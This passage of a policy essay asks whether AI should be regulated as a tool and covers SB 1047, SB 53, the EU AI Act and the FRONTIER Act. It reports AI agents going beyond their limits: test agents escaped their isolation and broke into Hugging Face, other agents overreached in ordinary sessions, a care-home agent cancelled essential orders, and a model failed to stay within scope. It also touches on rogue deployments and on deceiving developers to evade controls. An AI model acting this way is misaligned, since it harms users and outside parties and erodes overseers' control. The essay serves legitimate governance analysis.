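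The objection is correct about the extreme version of the theory, which holds that a system with dangerous goals would never reveal itself early. That version makes a clean record certain, so it also rules out an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and someone who believes it can't cite the attack as confirmation. Anyone who wants to count incidents as evidence for the theory has to count their absence as at least slight evidence against it.

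Most people who worry about machine goals hold a less extreme view. *AI 2027* tied the danger to the training of agents, so its prediction can turn out to be wrong once agents are trained. Other evidence, such as experiments on how training shapes behaviour, may support the theory. That evidence could justify the 30 percent estimate, but anyone who holds it would still have to revise it as new evidence comes in.

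The view that people cause all AI harm can be just as hard to refute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack a normal accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. The label may be apt, but complex systems with goals can have normal accidents too, and a critic who can apply the label to any incident afterward can't learn from incidents whether the view is true.

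Narayanan and Kapoor did make some testable predictions. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. But the predictions are about ability. If AI systems turn out to be superb persuaders, misalignment would be more dangerous, but not more likely. In their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction". That is reasonable advice for a government, but it makes their own view harder to test.

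They also recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what its results would mean. The two sides could settle on several observations of this kind.

- Independent researchers could measure severe overreach in ordinary agent sessions every year, with one definition and comparable tasks. If the rate fell well below 2 percent as models became more capable, without tighter safeguards, worriers should lower their estimates. If it rose, skeptics should raise theirs.
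- AISI could repeat its July runs on a sealed imitation of the internet, with correct prompts and an explicit ban on targeting outsiders. Human error would explain most of what happened if the misbehaviour disappeared, and much less if it continued.
- Most of the agents in these episodes broke rules in order to finish a task. It would be far more worrying if a model repeatedly sought the same unrequested outcome, such as wider access to computers, in unrelated tasks where that outcome was of no use. Several years of searching by outsiders with full access, and no such finding, should count heavily against dangerous goals.
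- The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models involved and examine their training data. It also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. If this reliably cured the misbehaviour, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good grounds for calling it an engineering problem. They would have to reconsider if it kept coming back in new forms.
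- METR has already made a forecast. It concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026. If agents were no better at it by then, the forecast would have failed. If they were much better, skeptics could still ask whether any agent had tried.

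## Whether the argument supports regulating AI as a tool

Researchers will need years to make these observations, but lawmakers are already writing rules. The critics' three premises are that human actions explain every documented harm, that no explanation needs a machine goal, and that only a harm that did need one would justify concern about misalignment. Even if all three are true, lawmakers would not know what rules to write, because "regulate AI as a tool" can mean very different things.

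Saying that AI is only a tool does not rule out making companies get approval before they release it. A shop can sell a kitchen knife to almost any adult, but a regulator must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, though neither tool has goals of its own. Lawfare points out that aviation also has rules on who can fly planes, how to maintain them and where they can land, and recommends that AI law likewise cover development, deployment and use.

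Premise 1 also leaves open whom to restrain. Suppose a thief uses an AI agent to empty the bank accounts of 300 pensioners. Three lawmakers could all accept premise 1 and still want different laws, without any of them appealing to machine goals. One who blames the thief will want stiffer sentences and better fraud checks at banks. One who blames the developer, for selling an agent that would do this for anyone, will want audits before the sale, liability after it, and duties on how the company trains and tests its models. A third might blame the thief but doubt that the police will catch him, and so want to keep such agents off the market.

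Some serious commentators want to keep dangerous models off the market. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" rules against selling some products. His examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are largely dangers of misuse. Although explosives have no goals of their own, many governments control their sale because people could misuse them.

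### Motors, blenders and California's SB 1047

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the best-known case for regulating applications rather than models. In 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The plan had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

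Ng compared a model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and examining the motor doesn't show whether the blender is safe. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of the application. They had made it that year in the AI Snake Oil article *AI safety is not a model property*, where they also criticized policymakers for seeking a training computation threshold without any meaningful basis for choosing one.

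The comparison works well for misuse, because a developer who lets anyone download a model can't know what people will build with it. But a motor can also be defective. If its insulation melts under load, it will start fires in both blenders and dialysis machines, and the manufacturer will be responsible. The overreaching agents in METR's collection are more like this defective motor than a sound motor used in a bomb, because they broke limits while doing ordinary work for users who wanted no harm. Looking for such a fault once in the model takes less work than looking for it in each of the thousands of products built on it.

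Ng's supporters can answer that even this fault depends on the product around the model. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack suggested that a commercial product's software and instructions can prevent most out-of-scope break-ins, and a law that required tests of only the model itself would miss this. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that ruling out either kind entirely is unhelpful. That seems right, so regulators need to be able to examine both the model and the way it is deployed.

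Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting. This is close to Ng's view. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not accept premise 3.

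California has since enacted laws of both kinds. SB 243 (2025) regulates a use, companion chatbots. Companies that run them must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. Wiener's SB 53 (2025) regulates the developers of the largest models. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as his SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but its duties are lighter and consist mostly of publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. The strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom apparently could accept a law that selects models by size if it required less of their developers.

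### Defences at the point of attack

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a better argument than the one about the motor. It argues that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. Its example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts, and then to write a friendly, persuasive email that mentions her interests. An honest salesman could make both requests. The plan that connects them makes them harmful, and that plan exists only in the criminal's own software.

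Refusing such requests would keep the model from helping the criminal, but would also make it useless to the salesman. The developer could give the model much more information about each user so that it could infer their intentions, but this would violate the basic computer security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs. It would also expose more private data to theft.

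Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be at the point of attack. The defences against phishing include email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that refuse unauthorised access, and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments can track access to dangerous materials. Such defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to protect against misaligned systems as well. They still credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs and making misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

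The argument about context is strong for misuse, but it does not apply to an agent that breaks an explicit prohibition. That agent has the context it needs because the prohibition is in its instructions, as it was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Testers could check whether a model obeys such a prohibition without knowing what future users intend.

The proposed defences did better in 2026. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents by itself, and an alert maintainer rejected the malicious code in the AISI episode. However, Hugging Face acted only after the agents had got in, and many possible victims are less prepared than a technology company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

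They call their wider strategy resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Most of the measures in it would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They treat some other measures separately, such as encouraging the open release of models and spreading authority among many regulators, and concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing these cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government that follows this advice is taking a position on misalignment, and it can't learn from a record of human fault whether that position is right.

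They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open release. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. If nonproliferation leaves many products relying on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A defence that depends on keeping models scarce also fails completely if somebody steals one or finds a cheaper way to train one.

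In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain when a rule is "extraordinary" and so needs an unusually good justification. The justification must be stronger if the rule restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or is imposed by bypassing normal democratic procedure. Restrictions on models can look bad by these criteria when the danger comes from users. But the criteria give little reason to object to a law requiring OpenAI to isolate its test agents properly, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, the harm has already happened, and Congress could pass the law in the ordinary way. Narayanan and Kapoor already count transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between the two sides, and they complain that Congress has not acted even on these.

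### Which measures need a concern about misalignment

The table lists seven measures that governments have adopted or considered. "Human fault" covers misuse, negligent deployment and corporate incentives.

| Measure | Does human fault alone justify it? | What would concern about misalignment add? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular uses | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Product liability | Yes | Almost nothing |
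| Containment standards for testing | Yes | Isolation strong enough for a system that looks for ways out |
| Incident reporting | Yes, including near misses | Reports of deception or evasion, even when nobody was in danger |
| Independent audits | Yes, of a company's procedures | Experiments on the model and access to its training records |
| Tests of whether a model stays within its authority | Partly, as a check for defects before sale | Tests before the company uses the model itself, with obstacles that tempt it to break rules |
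| Power to halt training | Only if training is already doing harm, or if nothing else could prevent serious misuse | Power to act before a model becomes hard to control |

Human fault alone justifies some version of the first five measures, so someone who accepts the critics' premises can support much more regulation than Ng or Andreessen wants. But that person may support weaker versions than the situation requires. A laboratory has to contain a dangerous virus even though viruses intend nothing, and careless staff are reason enough for the rule. The safety officer still has to know whether the virus spreads through the air, because a locked fridge is not enough if it does. Similarly, whoever writes a containment standard for AI agents needs to know whether an agent will look for another way out when one is blocked.

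Audits raise the same problem. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a discussion in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. An auditor who worries only about human fault might check that a company has a safety plan and follows it. OpenAI might have passed such an audit in early July, after repairing its server. An auditor who also worried about misalignment would have asked why the agents had broken into the server and whether they would do it again. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised the more familiar problem that auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them.

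The power to halt training is the hardest measure to justify from human fault. It can still be justified when training itself does harm, as when agents that OpenAI was training got around their isolation in May 2026. A factory inspector can likewise stop a machine that is injuring workers, whether or not the machine has goals. Stopping a run that has harmed nobody requires a forecast of harm. The forecast could be about people, for instance that terrorists would get hold of the finished model and nobody could stop them from using it. If the forecast is that the model will escape control, premise 3 rules it out until a harm has occurred, and by then the power may be of little use.

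Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Containment standards, incident reports and audits fit this advice well. So do tests of whether a model stays within its authority, which cost little compared with training a large model and produce results a customer would want even if nobody ever finds a dangerous goal. The power to halt training fits less well, because a mistaken order could cost a company a great deal and deprive the public of a useful product.

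### Public Citizen's letter

On 31 July 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen, about 40 other organisations and a number of academics wrote to Congress about the Hugging Face attack. *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) blamed "decisions OpenAI made during the development and evaluation" of its system. OpenAI had determined what the system could do, designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. The signers asked Congress to investigate and to consider legally enforceable standards for safety, security, containment and independent oversight. They also wanted states to remain free to adopt stronger protections.

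This is DAIR's version of premise 1, and it leads to duties during development and testing, the stages at which Ng wanted regulators to leave developers alone. The signers included groups that work on climate, voting and consumer rights, along with the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter DAIR had criticised. These groups could agree on the request because it does not depend on whether the agents had goals.

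The agreement might not last once Congress starts drafting a law. The letter describes a system that escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw and then planned a multi-stage break-in, but it does not specify how strict containment should be. A law could require companies to isolate their test systems and fix any known flaw before restarting a test. OpenAI did roughly that in early July, and the attack still happened. A stricter law would have kept the test off until investigators could explain the agents' behaviour. People who worry about misalignment would insist on the stricter law, while a signer who regards the attack as a plain engineering failure might accept the weaker one.

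Public Citizen also objected to leaving the matter to industry. Companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance after the attack, and the signers replied that a voluntary alliance can't force anyone to join, set uniform standards or hold members to account. This objection assumes only that companies under commercial pressure may break promises that cost them money.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

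On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The care-home agent that cancelled essential orders had the same fault, but OpenAI found the fault in Astra before any customer had the product.

Tool regulation would not necessarily have required the test. A ban on particular uses restricts what customers do, not how the developer tests. Product liability gives the developer a reason to test, because it may have to pay if an overreaching agent causes damage, but it doesn't require any particular test. A duty to check products for known defects before sale, like those for cars and medical devices, would come closest to requiring it. Overreach was a well-known defect of AI agents by September 2026, and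 a competent testing standard for them would have covered it.

Much of what people knew about this defect, however, came from laboratory experiments and tests in which nobody was hurt. Under a strict reading of premise 3, regulators would have had to disregard that research until an agent harmed somebody outside the laboratory. Critics could reply that premise 3 is about fear of machine goals and that regulators may study reliability however they like. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a lot. If regulators may require tests of whether a system keeps working around prohibitions to finish its task, they are testing for machine goals in the behavioural sense, even if they call it reliability testing.

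A duty that begins at the point of sale also doesn't cover the developer's own use of a product, which can continue after the product is shelved. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a test required only before sale would not have applied to it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had complained that many proposed rules fail to account for the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. The events of 2026 support at least this criticism, since the most serious incident happened before there was any product.

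Skeptics can take some encouragement from the shelving, since no federal law made OpenAI run the test or act on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense, and they point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's lax self-driving unit. They still want safety regulation to fill the gaps the market leaves. OpenAI also made its decision two months after a scandal, with officials and reporters watching. In July, under commercial pressure and with less attention, it had restarted a test that it should have kept off. One good decision in September is weak evidence of what OpenAI or its competitors would do under less scrutiny.

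### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and some models themselves, so European law has already rejected the idea that regulators should look only at applications. The Act bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets heavier duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and deciding who gets public benefits, though the high-risk duties do not apply yet. These rules would cover the invented benefits agency. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents.

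The reporting duty may be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies it to the Hugging Face attack and finds key limitations. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which might cover OpenAI's unreleased model but not the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The article argues that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. It mentions two others from 2026, one at RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

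California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that this provision could apply to the attack, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. Even then, OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk was great enough, and any report would have gone to the state rather than the public.

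The clause about deception applies specifically to systems that act against their makers' intentions, so California has already gone slightly beyond regulating AI as a tool. The law also covers some activity inside companies. According to the text on Counsel Stack, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and large developers have a confidential channel for submitting summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state still depends on what the developer notices and chooses to classify as serious.

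Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want an investigator who is independent of the company. In a Guardian article described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The body could compel documents and testimony and call in outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only after a clearly defined trigger and would examine only the incident. Both sides have reason to want such a body, because Wijk and colleagues could not examine the facts about training and safeguards that would show how much of the attack to attribute to carelessness and how much to the model.

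Regulating uses of AI instead of models has not been easy in the United States. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version based on notifying people (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. People who oppose rules on models because they think regulators should focus on uses should have regretted the change.

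Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states that its purpose is federal oversight of "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, so it covers how AI is built as well as how it is used. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports and license private auditors. An earlier draft required audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

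Human fault could justify nearly all of this. The main exception may be a power, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A model that terrorists were about to use would qualify, but the power over development and internal use makes most sense if the model itself might be the danger.

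Crowell & Moring's survey shows how widely the other federal proposals differ.

- Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. They need no view about machine goals.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act has a title that suggests machine goals, but it would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to write standards for how organisations use agents securely.
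- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down, so it depends heavily on a concern about misalignment.

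The FRONTIER Act is changing as its supporters negotiate. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan proposed on 19 November to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says she also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

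Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. All three speakers on the Washington panel on 1 December thought AI needs more oversight. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a bill to be signed in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be.
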